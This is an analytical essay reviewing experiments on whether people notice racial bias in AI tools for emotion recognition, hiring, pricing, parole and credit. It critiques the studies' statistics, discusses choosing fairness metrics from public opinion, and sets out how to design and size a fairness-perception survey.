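In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) showed people samples of the pictures supposedly used to train an AI system to recognise emotions in faces. They built 12 versions of the system and ran three online experiments with 769 people in total.

| Experiment | Participants | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| First | Mixed, mostly White | Happy faces mostly White, sad faces mostly Black |
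| Second | Mixed, mostly White | Some races missing, for example only White faces for both emotions |
| Third | Equal numbers of Black and White people | Happy White and sad Black, the reverse, all White, all Black, or no link between race and emotion |

The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most said they saw no bias. That count alone is weak evidence that people miss bias, since anyone who saw no bias in a balanced sample was right. Chen describes a more informative comparison in Elon University's *Chris Chen advances AI communication research with new publications*, in which people thought a sample of happy White and unhappy Black faces was just as biased as a balanced one.

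Equal averages do not prove that nobody noticed the bias. The 769 people were spread over 12 versions, an average of 64 per version. With two groups of that size, a true difference of a third of a standard deviation would reach statistical significance only about half the time.

The question also required participants to notice that race and emotion were correlated in the pictures, and then to realise that a system trained on them might treat a Black face as a sign of unhappiness. Someone who noticed the correlation but assumed that the software looks only at mouths and eyes would also say that it treats everyone equally. Sundar thinks people missed the correlation, "even when it was staring them in the face". Asking participants what share of the happy faces were White would have tested this.

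People did notice bias when the system's results showed it, for example when it read White faces correctly and misread Black ones. They then judged the system by its mistakes and ignored the training pictures. Chen and Sundar found something similar in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, an earlier experiment with 430 people. Signs of careful labelling raised trust in a system, but not when its results showed racial bias.

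People do pay some attention to training data. In *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), an experiment with 597 people, participants expected more fairness and had more trust when cues indicated that the training data or its labellers were racially diverse. People may respond to a cue that points out diversity but still overlook a lack of diversity in a set of pictures.

In the third experiment, Black participants were more likely than White participants to see bias, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Penn State's summary, that most users missed the bias unless they belonged to the negatively portrayed group, is broader than the reported result, which concerns only Black participants. If belonging to the group were enough, White participants should have objected when the unhappy faces were White, but neither the university's account nor the paper's abstract mentions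 such a reaction. Perhaps people notice an unflattering pattern more easily when they have encountered the stereotype before. Whatever the reason, a company that tested the system mainly on White users would probably hear few objections.

### A hiring tool that marks down Turkish applicants

A recruiter with a scoring tool has a better chance of spotting bias because they see the applicants side by side. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, put 260 German-speaking adults in this position. Each participant helped fill two jobs, manager and software developer. For each job, they saw eight male applicants, each with a photo, name, age, short career history and a score from 0 to 100 for how well he fitted the job. Participants could change any score.

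The applicants came in equally qualified pairs. For half of the participants, the scores within a pair differed by no more than two points. For the other half, the two applicants with Turkish names scored ten points lower than their German counterparts. The program then announced two finalists. The researchers had chosen them in advance, although the program supposedly took participants' changes into account. In the biased version, neither finalist had a Turkish name.

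Afterwards, 54 of the 130 people who had used the biased tool said that it favoured Germans, as did 15 of the 130 who had used the unbiased one. If those 15 reflect how often people say yes regardless of what they have seen, some of the 54 were guessing too, and only about a third of those who had used the biased tool detected the bias. (If a share *d* detected it and 11.5% of the rest said yes anyway, the total comes to 41.5% when *d* is 34%.) Even this estimate may be too high, because the question named German applicants and so hinted at what to look for.

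Participants also rated the statement that the algorithm had evaluated all applicants fairly.

| Participants | Number | Average fairness rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Biased tool, reported the bias | 54 | 2.44 |
| Biased tool, did not report it | 76 | 3.80 |
| Biased tool, everyone | 130 | 3.24 |
| Unbiased tool, everyone | 130 | 3.67 |

People who missed the bias rated the biased tool slightly higher, by 0.13, than participants rated the unbiased one. That difference is no larger than its standard error, so it may be chance. The average for the unbiased tool, in the last row, also includes 15 people who thought they saw bias in it. If they rated it as harshly as the 54 people who noticed the bias rated the biased tool, the other 115 averaged 3.83, almost the same as the 3.80 among people who missed the bias. A ten-point penalty for Turkish applicants apparently made no difference to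 perceived fairness among people who didn't notice it.

The gap of 1.36 points between people who did and did not report the bias probably overstates the effect of noticing it, because people who already distrusted algorithms may have been quicker to see bias or to say that they had. When asked to rate the fairness of algorithms in general from 0 to 100, people who reported the bias gave an average of 39, and those who did not gave 51. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach treat this difference as an effect of noticing. But the average was 46 both for everyone who used the biased tool and for everyone who used the unbiased one. If noticing had lowered the ratings of 54 people by 12 points, the average for the biased tool's users should have been about five points lower. The people who reported the bias were probably more sceptical of algorithms to begin with.

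#### Correcting scores without seeing a pattern

Participants who used the biased tool changed its scores by about a quarter more than the others did. The published averages imply that their edits closed about four points of the ten-point gap between Turkish and German applicants, compared with changes to the unbiased scores. Yet people who made larger changes were no more likely to report the bias. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach suggest that some participants saw that a score didn't fit an applicant's qualifications and corrected it without realising that the errors were related to the applicants' origin.

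This is partly reassuring, because a reviewer can reduce an injustice without recognising it. But more than half the penalty remained, and a reviewer who thinks the mistakes are isolated has no reason to warn anyone about the tool.

The researchers also report that people with more negative feelings about Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias, but the evidence for this is thin. The analysis covers all 260 participants, half of whom had no bias to notice, so it mostly measures who is inclined to say that a tool favours Germans. The statistical model classified 73.5% of people correctly, the same share as guessing that nobody reported bias (191 of 260).

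Nearly four in five participants also had no experience in human resources, and each saw only four Turkish applicants. A professional who reviewed hundreds of applications would have more chances to notice the pattern but less time for each application.

### Explanations that made bids less equal

In *The Effects of AI Biases and Explanations on Human Decision Fairness* (2023), Wang, Liang and Yin found that having the tool explain each recommendation, an obvious remedy, made the problem worse. Their 459 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers, acted as travel agents bidding for one-night stays in New York. A bid succeeded if it was at least the host's asking price, and the agent then earned half of what was left of the client's budget. Participants therefore did best by guessing the asking price and bidding just above it.

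A control group bid without help. For their first ten bids, the others saw a prediction of the asking price from one of two AI models. The researchers trained one model on real listings, in which Black hosts charged less than White hosts, without correcting for race. They trained the other to make predictions that were nearly independent of race. Half of the people with each model also saw an explanation that coloured each feature of the listing red if it raised the predicted price and blue if it lowered it. With the biased model, the colours showed that having a Black host lowered the predicted price considerably.

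Participants without AI bid about equally for Black and White hosts. With the biased model, the median participant offered Black hosts less than White hosts by 8.2% of the client's budget, or about $16 on a $200 budget. With the corrected model, the difference was 0.4%. Bids made with the biased model were less skewed than the model's own predictions.

The explanations had a smaller effect. The median difference grew from 1.1% to 2.3% of the budget when participants saw them. In the clearest test, participants saw two very similar listings in a row, with hosts of different races, and the median difference was zero without explanations and 3.6% with them. These figures combine the two models, so they do not isolate the effect of explanations for the biased model.

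Wang, Liang and Yin suggest that the colours made the bias look like a real pattern in the data, and therefore justified. That is plausible, and the payment scheme gave people a reason to act on the pattern. Black hosts did ask for less than White hosts with similar listings ($135 a night compared with $162), so participants who learned that race lowered the price could use it to earn more. They may have noticed that the model used race and then used it themselves. The researchers did not ask what participants thought of the model, so it is unclear whether they failed to see the bias or saw it and found it useful.

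When participants went back to bidding alone, the groups no longer differed significantly. Participants had made only ten bids with the model, though, and had not yet learned which ones had succeeded.

### Charts of an AI's bias in parole decisions

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried explaining the bias itself, rather than a price as the coloured features did. They asked 48 Americans (12 Black men, 12 Black women, 12 White men and 12 White women) to grant or deny parole. They took the cases from the COMPAS data and copied each criminal history across race and sex, so that every group had the same histories and reoffending rate.

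Each participant made decisions in three ways, in varying order: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation and a chart. A dotted line on the chart showed the AI's overall bias, meaning the gap between Black and White people in how often its recommendations to deny parole were right. Bars showed how much each feature, such as prior crimes, contributed to that gap. The recommendations did not come from a real AI. Half were right and half were wrong, and the researchers generated the charts at random, half with high bias and half with low.

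People agreed with 58.9% of the AI's recommendations without a chart and 56.6% with one, which is not a significant difference. But total agreement could stay the same even if people reacted sensibly to the charts. Someone who learned that the AI was biased against Black candidates might reject more of its denials for Black candidates and accept more of its approvals.

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made people's own decisions fairer, because the gaps between how participants treated Black and White candidates were smallest with the charts. But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap and ignored its direction, and gaps measured this way shrink as decisions accumulate, even for someone with no bias.

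Suppose a participant decides every case by tossing a coin. Among the 8 cases judged alone, only two Black and two White candidates would not reoffend, so the rate of wrongful denial for each race must be 0%, 50% or 100%. The two rates will match with probability 6/16, differ by 50 points with probability 8/16, and differ by 100 points with probability 2/16. The expected gap is 37.5 points, even though the decisions don't depend on race. The table gives the corresponding figures for each condition.

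| Average gap between races, in percentage points | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI (16) | With AI and chart (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share denied parole: participants | 27.1 | 18.8 | 14.4 |
| Share denied parole: coin tosses | 27.3 | 19.6 | 14.0 |
| Wrongful denials: participants | 39.6 | 19.8 | 17.0 |
| Wrongful denials: coin tosses | 37.5 | 27.3 | 19.6 |

The participants' gaps in the share denied parole are almost exactly what coin tosses would produce. Their gaps in wrongful denials are also close to what coin tosses would produce, except for a lower figure in the condition with recommendations but no charts. Daish and colleagues report that the differing numbers of questions had no significant effect in a simulation before the study, but by this calculation the effect is large enough to explain most of the improvement. Comparing eight decisions from each condition would remove this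 effect. Until someone does that, the study is not good evidence that the charts reduced bias, or even that participants were biased without them.

The researchers also found that participants' denials were right more often with charts (62.8%) than with recommendations only (53.5%) or when participants decided alone (45.3%). The 45.3% figure is odd because overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. When half of the candidates reoffend, anyone who is right about most cases must also be right about most of the people they deny. The researchers may have scored participants who denied nobody as zero, and such participants would be more common among people making only eight decisions.

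After watching a video that explained the charts, participants identified the amount of bias correctly 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time, a finding that does not depend on the number of decisions. Daish and colleagues call this a high degree of understanding, but participants misread which group, if any, the AI disadvantaged in four cases out of ten. Telling users about a bias as they make a decision therefore does not guarantee that they understand it.

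The two studies of explanations therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The bidding experiment gives reasonable evidence that showing people how a model uses race can lead them to use race too, at least when they profit from it. The parole experiment tested a different kind of explanation without such a reward, and that explanation's effect on fairness remains uncertain.

### Complaints and ratings as evidence

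Organisations often have only complaints and satisfaction surveys to go on, and the hiring experiment suggests what these would look like for a biased tool. Participants said whether they were satisfied with each pair of finalists. They were dissatisfied with 60% of the biased tool's selections and 50% of the unbiased tool's. The difference is statistically significant, but a company that used only the biased tool would have nothing to compare the 60% with. The average fairness rating of 3.24 would not alarm the company either, since it is above the midpoint of the scale.

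The reasons people gave would not help much to identify the bias. Dissatisfied participants picked one thing the tool should weigh more heavily. Across both versions, they asked for applicants with more previous experience 101 times out of 286, and applicants from more varied backgrounds 44 times. A manager reading these complaints would probably adjust how the tool scores experience.

Asking users directly about bias distinguished the two tools better. Of those who used the biased tool, 42% reported that it favoured Germans, compared with 12% for the unbiased tool. Users' reports are therefore some evidence of bias when there are many of them and reports on a similar tool to compare them with. Low complaint rates and high fairness ratings alone are weak evidence that errors are even, because most users of the biased tool did not report the bias and were as content as users of the unbiased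 one. Good ratings may also reflect how little an organisation discloses. In the Mechanical Turk experiment on "Masters" status, uneven errors seemed to lower ratings less when the platform published no details of its algorithm.

Applicants have even less information than recruiters. Mehmet sees his own score but not Michael's. If a tool wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants in one group and 13% in another, rejected applicants in both groups get the same letter, and each can reasonably attribute it to bad luck or a stronger competitor. To find the gap, they would have to know who else applied, who was qualified and who was rejected.

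## Using evidence on perceptions to choose metrics and design evaluations

Unlike applicants and defendants, the people who build or buy a prediction tool can check its errors for every group. They have to decide which measures should be equal across groups, because no imperfect tool can equalize all of them when base rates differ. Some researchers have begun to ask members of the public to make that choice.

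### Asking people to pick the measure

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave 30 people with no training in AI a job that usually falls to developers. Each person spent nearly two hours with a model that predicted whether 200 people in a German dataset were good credit risks. They picked the features, such as gender or age, on which the model should not discriminate. Then they chose a measure of fairness for each feature and said how far the model could depart from it. The researchers analysed the choices of 26 people, who made 128 pairings of a feature with a measure. (They left out four who cared only about which information the model should use to judge whether someone could afford a loan.)

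| Measure | What should be the same | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | A person's prediction, if one feature changes and the others do not | 31 |
| Custom | Whatever the participant specified | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Share predicted good, among creditworthy people in each group | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Share predicted good, among people who match on a relevant feature such as loan size | 18 |
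| Consistency | Predictions for people with similar records | 18 |
| Equalized odds | Share predicted good, among creditworthy people and also among everyone else | 10 |
| Predictive equality, or the outcome test | Share predicted good among people who are not creditworthy, or share creditworthy among those predicted good | 3 in total |
| Demographic parity | Share predicted good, among everyone in each group | 0 |

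The outcome test is another name for predictive parity, the property that the maker of COMPAS appealed to, and participants hardly ever chose it.

Counterfactual fairness was the most popular choice, but the study used a weak version of it, in which a model passed if changing someone's gender and nothing else left the prediction the same. Any model that ignores gender passes this test, even if it wrongly rejects far more creditworthy women than men because of other information. The original definition is stricter because it also changes anything gender affects, such as income. The result therefore resembles the preference for blindness in the job-advert experiment by Morse and colleagues.

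Participants still seemed to care about errors. They chose equal opportunity or equalized odds, which both require equal rates of wrongful denial, a total of 30 times. At least six of the custom measures also combined equal opportunity with counterfactual fairness. Many people apparently wanted a model that both ignores the feature and makes errors evenly across groups, which may be impossible.

Twenty of the 26 participants used different measures for different features. They most often chose counterfactual fairness for age and for whether the applicant had a telephone. Equalized odds was the most common choice for foreign-worker status, the feature closest to race in this dataset, though only 5 of the 21 people who selected that feature chose that measure. A ranking of measures across all features may therefore be a poor guide to which measure people want for race.

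Participants also set strict limits. Those who chose equalized odds for foreign workers would tolerate a departure of 3.2% on average, whereas developers often allow 10% or 20%. A limit this strict is hard to check. Suppose a model's true rate of wrongly rejecting creditworthy applicants is 24% in both groups, and an auditor samples 100 creditworthy applicants from each. The auditor would find a gap of more than 3.2 percentage points about six times in ten by chance alone.

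#### Inferring priorities from choices

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, inferred people's priorities instead of asking for them. In their experiment, 837 American Mechanical Turk workers chose twenty times between two hypothetical models for matching applicants to jobs. Each time they saw ten applicants' race and expertise, whether an employer had hired them, and what each model had predicted. The researchers assumed that a person scores each model by adding up seven measures, each multiplied by a personal weight. If the two scores are V₁ and V₂, the person chooses the first model with probability

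$$\frac{e^{V_1}}{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}$$

They estimated the weights that best explained each person's choices, and a program then sorted people with similar weights into clusters.

Four of the measures concern performance: accuracy, precision (another name for positive predictive value), sensitivity (the share of hired applicants whom the model predicted employers would hire) and specificity (the share of rejected applicants whom it predicted employers would reject). Two compare Black and White applicants. Disparate impact is the share of Black applicants predicted to be hired divided by the share of White applicants predicted to be hired, and equality of opportunity is the same ratio among applicants whom employers hired. The seventh is the share of all applicants who are both highly skilled and predicted to be hired, although it is called counterfactual fairness. A model could score well on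 it while rejecting skilled Black applicants, as long as it accepted enough skilled White ones.

| Cluster | People | Main pattern |
|---|---|---|
| A | 377 | For specificity, against precision |
| B | 368 | For precision, against specificity |
| C | 41 | For equality of opportunity and for accepting skilled applicants |
| D | 29 | Against both of these |
| E | 22 | For disparate impact, against equality of opportunity |

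In Yokota and Nakao's study, the 89% of participants in clusters A and B showed no clear preference about any of the three fairness measures. They warn that a designer who averages everyone's preferences could overlook the minority who do care about fairness.

That warning is sensible, but the clusters may not be real. Precision and specificity tend to rise and fall together, because both fall when a model wrongly predicts that someone will be hired. Twenty choices are also very few for estimating seven weights, so the estimates can easily give one measure a large positive weight and the other a large negative one by chance. That would produce two mirror-image clusters of about the same size, even if most people had clicked at random. The researchers could check by holding back some of each person's choices and testing whether weights estimated from the rest predict them.

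The sample is also not typical of job seekers, since almost 95% of participants said they had developed a machine learning model. Only 92 participants were not White, and 77 of those were in clusters A and B. The researchers associate clusters D and E with being non-White based on only ten people.

### What interviews add

A rating or a choice doesn't show how someone understood the question. Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021), in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, interviewed eight social work students and four parents for about 90 minutes each. They asked about a tool that helps hotline staff decide which reports to investigate by predicting which children are at high risk of abuse. Participants said whether a fair tool should meet each of three conditions for five features, including the family's race.

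Equalized odds got the most support, with 8 of the 12 participants endorsing it for every feature. Participants endorsed demographic parity in 43% of cases and leaving the feature out of the model in 42%. For race, 6 of the 12 supported demographic parity, and 6 supported leaving race out.

In the interviews, the same "no" could mean different things. Asked whether a fair tool should flag equal shares of each group, one parent said no because a tool could be fair without doing so. Another said no because forcing the shares to match would be "manipulating the situation". Neither was saying that equal shares would be unfair if they arose on their own. A "yes" could also be ambiguous. One student endorsed equalized odds for every feature but did not want to lower any group's accuracy to achieve it, and said that whether a gap was unfair "depends on why the difference is there".

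Participants also disagreed about what being flagged means. One student thought families of colour should get priority because they need help most. Critics of these tools often worry instead that agencies investigate poor and Black families too much. People who want more Black families flagged and people who want fewer flagged may both be trying to protect them, so it is unclear which error counts as the wrongful denial. Some participants called a prediction unfair simply because they thought it was wrong about one child.

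Twelve participants are too few to show how common any of these views are. Only one was Black, and Cheng and colleagues do not say that any of the parents had been investigated. But a survey designer could use these interviews to write better questions, for example by asking separately whether a gap is unfair and whether an agency should be required to remove it.

### The same data in words and in dots

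People can answer even a clear question differently depending on how researchers display the data. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) recruited 80 Americans and analysed 75 people's answers. Participants judged whether an algorithm should use certain facts, such as age or number of prior convictions, to predict reoffending or loan default. Some saw the data as a scatterplot and others as a short written summary. For half of each group, the display separated people who had reoffended or defaulted from those who had not.

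The effect of the format depended on the fact. In the lending scenario without outcomes, the published estimates imply that text, compared with scatterplots, cut the odds of including the applicant's age by more than half and roughly doubled the odds of including the loan amount. If half of the people who saw scatterplots would include each fact, about 31% of those who read the text would include age and about 68% would include the loan amount. Separating the outcomes made people less willing to include facts about defendants but had no clear effect for loans.

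The two formats conveyed slightly different information, since the text summarised subgroups while the scatterplot showed individual points. Several people who saw scatterplots separated by outcome also said they struggled to read them. Some of the difference may therefore come from misreading rather than from a change of mind about fairness. These participants were judging what goes into a model, not its errors, but the same problem could affect judgments of error rates. An evaluator can test this by randomly assigning participants to one of two formats and reporting the results for both.

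### Should public opinion set the measure?

One argument for letting people's perceptions decide is that a tool needs public consent to work. Cheng and colleagues give the example of software that proposed new school start times in Boston. Its designers wanted to cut bus costs and improve racial equity but overlooked the burden on families with children at several schools, particularly poorer parents with inflexible jobs. The plan failed for lack of support. Lima and colleagues note that studying perceptions can help align the development and regulation of algorithms with public expectations.

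A second argument is that mathematics can't settle which metric to use. Chouldechova's theorem proves that a designer must give up some fairness criterion, but it doesn't determine which one. That is a value judgement, and it isn't obvious why an engineer should make it. Srivastava and colleagues drew the strong conclusion that the right measure is "the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the given context".

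Cooper (2020), in *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, objects that using people's perceptions to choose a metric assumes they are good judges of fairness and broadly agree about it. Americans have argued for decades about affirmative action, which gives some preference to groups that have faced discrimination. Some White Americans consider it unfair to them. If most people in a survey rejected a measure for that reason, a designer would still have to ask whether they were right.

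Self-interest gives another reason for doubt. In the "Masters" experiment by Wang and colleagues, failing lowered people's ratings far more than uneven errors did.

People may also misunderstand what they are endorsing. In the hiring study by Saha and colleagues, participants averaged 53% on a test of the fairness rule they had just read about. Most of the questions were true-or-false or yes-or-no, so guessing would have scored nearly as well. Participants' scores were unrelated to how well they thought they understood the rule. Those with lower scores objected to the rule slightly less, although the correlation was very weak (−0.11). People can also be content with a biased system because they have not noticed the bias, as happened with the hiring tool that marked down Turkish applicants.

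Better explanations could reduce misunderstanding, but a majority's ratings could still outweigh those of the people a tool harms. Suppose 87 White residents rate a bail tool 5 out of 7 for fairness and 13 Black residents rate it 2. The average is 4.6, which is above the midpoint, even though every Black resident thinks the tool is unfair.

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, describe a real system that followed people's preferences and made an inequality worse. From 2011, San Francisco let families rank the city's schools and used an algorithm to satisfy as many of their preferences as possible. Better-off White parents tended to want the same few schools, and families without a car or time to travel could not realistically choose distant ones. Segregation increased, and the schools would have remained segregated even if every child had got their first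 choice. In 2018 the district voted to replace the system.

The comparison with fairness surveys is imperfect, because parents were choosing schools for their own children, not judging what would be fair to everyone. But Robertson and Salehi's criticism of fixed lists of options applies to both. Families could rank the existing schools but could not use the form to ask for a better one nearby. Most surveys about fairness measures also limit people to the options listed. When Luo and colleagues let people write their own measure, doing so was the second most common choice.

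Researchers also have not found a single fairness measure that the public prefers. Demographic parity matched the judgments of most participants in the experiment by Srivastava and colleagues, but nobody chose it in the credit study. Equal false positive rates did well in the bail experiment, and equalized odds did well in the child welfare interviews. Because the studies differed in their options, displays and subjects, an agency could find support for almost any measure by choosing which study to follow.

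People's preferences among fairness metrics do not clearly reflect a judgement about which errors do the most harm. Haider, Clifton and Yin (2024), in *Do Crowdsourced Fairness Preferences Correlate with Risk Perceptions?*, tested this with 213 Americans, using predictions of who needs intensive care, who may use a medical device, and which rent payments are fraudulent. Participants could often tell which mistakes were worse, but there was little sign that they preferred to equalise those mistakes. However, they could choose only between equal shares of positive predictions, equal reliability of positive predictions, and equal reliability of negative predictions. Someone who worried most about false alarms might have wanted equal false positive rates, which were not an option.

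Several researchers take a position between these views. Saxena and colleagues call public attitudes "a useful and important input" to discussion between technologists and ethicists, and Robertson and Salehi call preferences a useful signal that needs to be combined with public deliberation. In 2014, San Francisco officials rejected the idea of giving local children higher priority after simulations showed that it would make access to good schools less equal. Members of the public could look at similar simulations before saying which errors they want to equalise.

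This middle position seems right. Surveys can reveal objections that designers have missed, explanations that people misread, and groups that feel wronged. An agency should take those findings seriously even when few people object. But majority acceptance of a gap in wrongful jailings does not by itself justify the gap to the people wrongly jailed.

### Designing an evaluation

Suppose a county wants to know how residents would judge the bail tool in the worked example, which jails everyone it flags. It could show each participant one of these versions:

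| Version | Wrongly jailed in A | Wrongly jailed in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 150 of 500 (30%) | 90 of 700 (13%) | 240 |
| Even, same total | 100 of 500 (20%) | 140 of 700 (20%) | 240 |
| Even, more errors | 150 of 500 (30%) | 210 of 700 (30%) | 360 |

Every version misses the same number of reoffenders. The first two differ only in how wrongful jailings are distributed across the groups, so comparing them isolates the effect of the gap. A comparison of the first and third shows whether people prefer equality even when it jails 120 more innocent people and helps nobody. The second version would need better predictions for group A, so the county should not present it as a real option unless someone can build it.

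1. Name the statistical measure. Participants should read that the tool jails 30% of the people in group A who would not reoffend, not that it is "biased" or "less accurate" for them. They should also see the base rates, or the researchers should randomly vary whether they do.

2. Report the level of error as well as the gap. Rates of 30% and 13% have the same gap as rates of 60% and 43%, but the second tool jails far more innocent people.

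3. Show how many people the tool wrongly denies bail. "150 of 500" makes it harder to mistake a share of innocent defendants for a share of all defendants. Counts can mislead by themselves, though. In the second version, more people in B than in A go to jail wrongly, although the rates are equal. Participants need both figures.

4. Ask about bias and fairness separately. Haider and colleagues did this, and also asked whether each model was useful. The answers should be balanced around a neutral midpoint, so that "somewhat biased" does not count as "not biased". A third question should ask whether the county ought to use the tool.

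5. Test comprehension. Researchers could ask how many of every 100 innocent people in group B the tool jails. The right answer is 13. Someone who answers 30 has probably confused the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong, and someone who answers 9 has probably divided by everyone in the group. Saha and colleagues found that people with degrees understood the rules better, so excluding everyone who fails would skew the sample towards graduates. The county should report results with and without them.

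6. Recruit enough people from the groups the tool affects. Haider and colleagues recruited almost equal numbers of White and non-White participants. Experience matters as well as race. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, people who had attended a bail hearing thought it less fair to use a defendant's juvenile record. A county outside the United States and Europe has a further reason to run its own study. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies and found that almost all the data came from Western democracies.

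7. Vary who is harmed. For half of the participants, group A should be Black and group B White, and for the other half the reverse. The researchers can then test directly whether the same gap bothers people more when it hurts Black defendants.

8. Compare the tool with a human baseline. Some participants should see the same errors credited to a judge, much as Mok and colleagues credited the same loan predictions to a model or an analyst. If the county can estimate its judges' actual error rates, other participants should see those beside the tool's. Such estimates are difficult, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

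9. Register the analysis in advance. Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish their main comparison, their rule for excluding people and the number of tests they plan. If each person gives several ratings, the analysis must not treat them as coming from different people. van Berkel and colleagues seem to have made this mistake when they compared women's ratings with men's, because the test statistic they report is larger than 75 people could produce.

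### How many participants it takes

In the "Masters" experiment, uneven errors lowered ratings by 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5. Suppose the county wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the usual 5% significance level. The number of people it needs in each condition is

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 1.5^2}{0.4^2} \approx 220$$

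The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 2 is there because the effect is a difference between two averages, each with its own random error.

To test whether the gap matters more when it hurts Black defendants, the county needs four conditions: uneven and even errors with Black defendants in group A, and the same two with White defendants in group A. It then compares the effect of uneven errors in the first pair with the effect in the second. This comparison uses four averages instead of two, each with its own chance error, so the county needs twice as many participants per condition for the same precision.

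| What the study should detect | People per condition | Total |
|---|---|---|
| An effect of 0.4 points | 221 | 442 |
| A difference of 0.4 points between two effects | 442 | 1,768 |
| A difference of 0.2 points between two effects | 1,766 | 7,064 |

The last row is probably the most realistic. If uneven errors lower ratings by 0.5 points when they hurt Black defendants and by 0.3 when they hurt White defendants, the difference to detect is only 0.2 points. By the same formula, a study with about 42 people per condition, like the bail experiment by Harrison and colleagues, could reliably detect only simple effects of about 0.9 points or more on this scale.

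A large sample can still include too few people from the affected group. About 13% of Americans are Black, so a representative sample of 1,768 would include roughly 240 Black participants, or 60 per condition. A comparison of two conditions would then reliably detect an effect among Black participants only if it were nearly 0.8 points or larger. To detect an effect of 0.4 points, the county would need about 220 Black participants in each of the two conditions.
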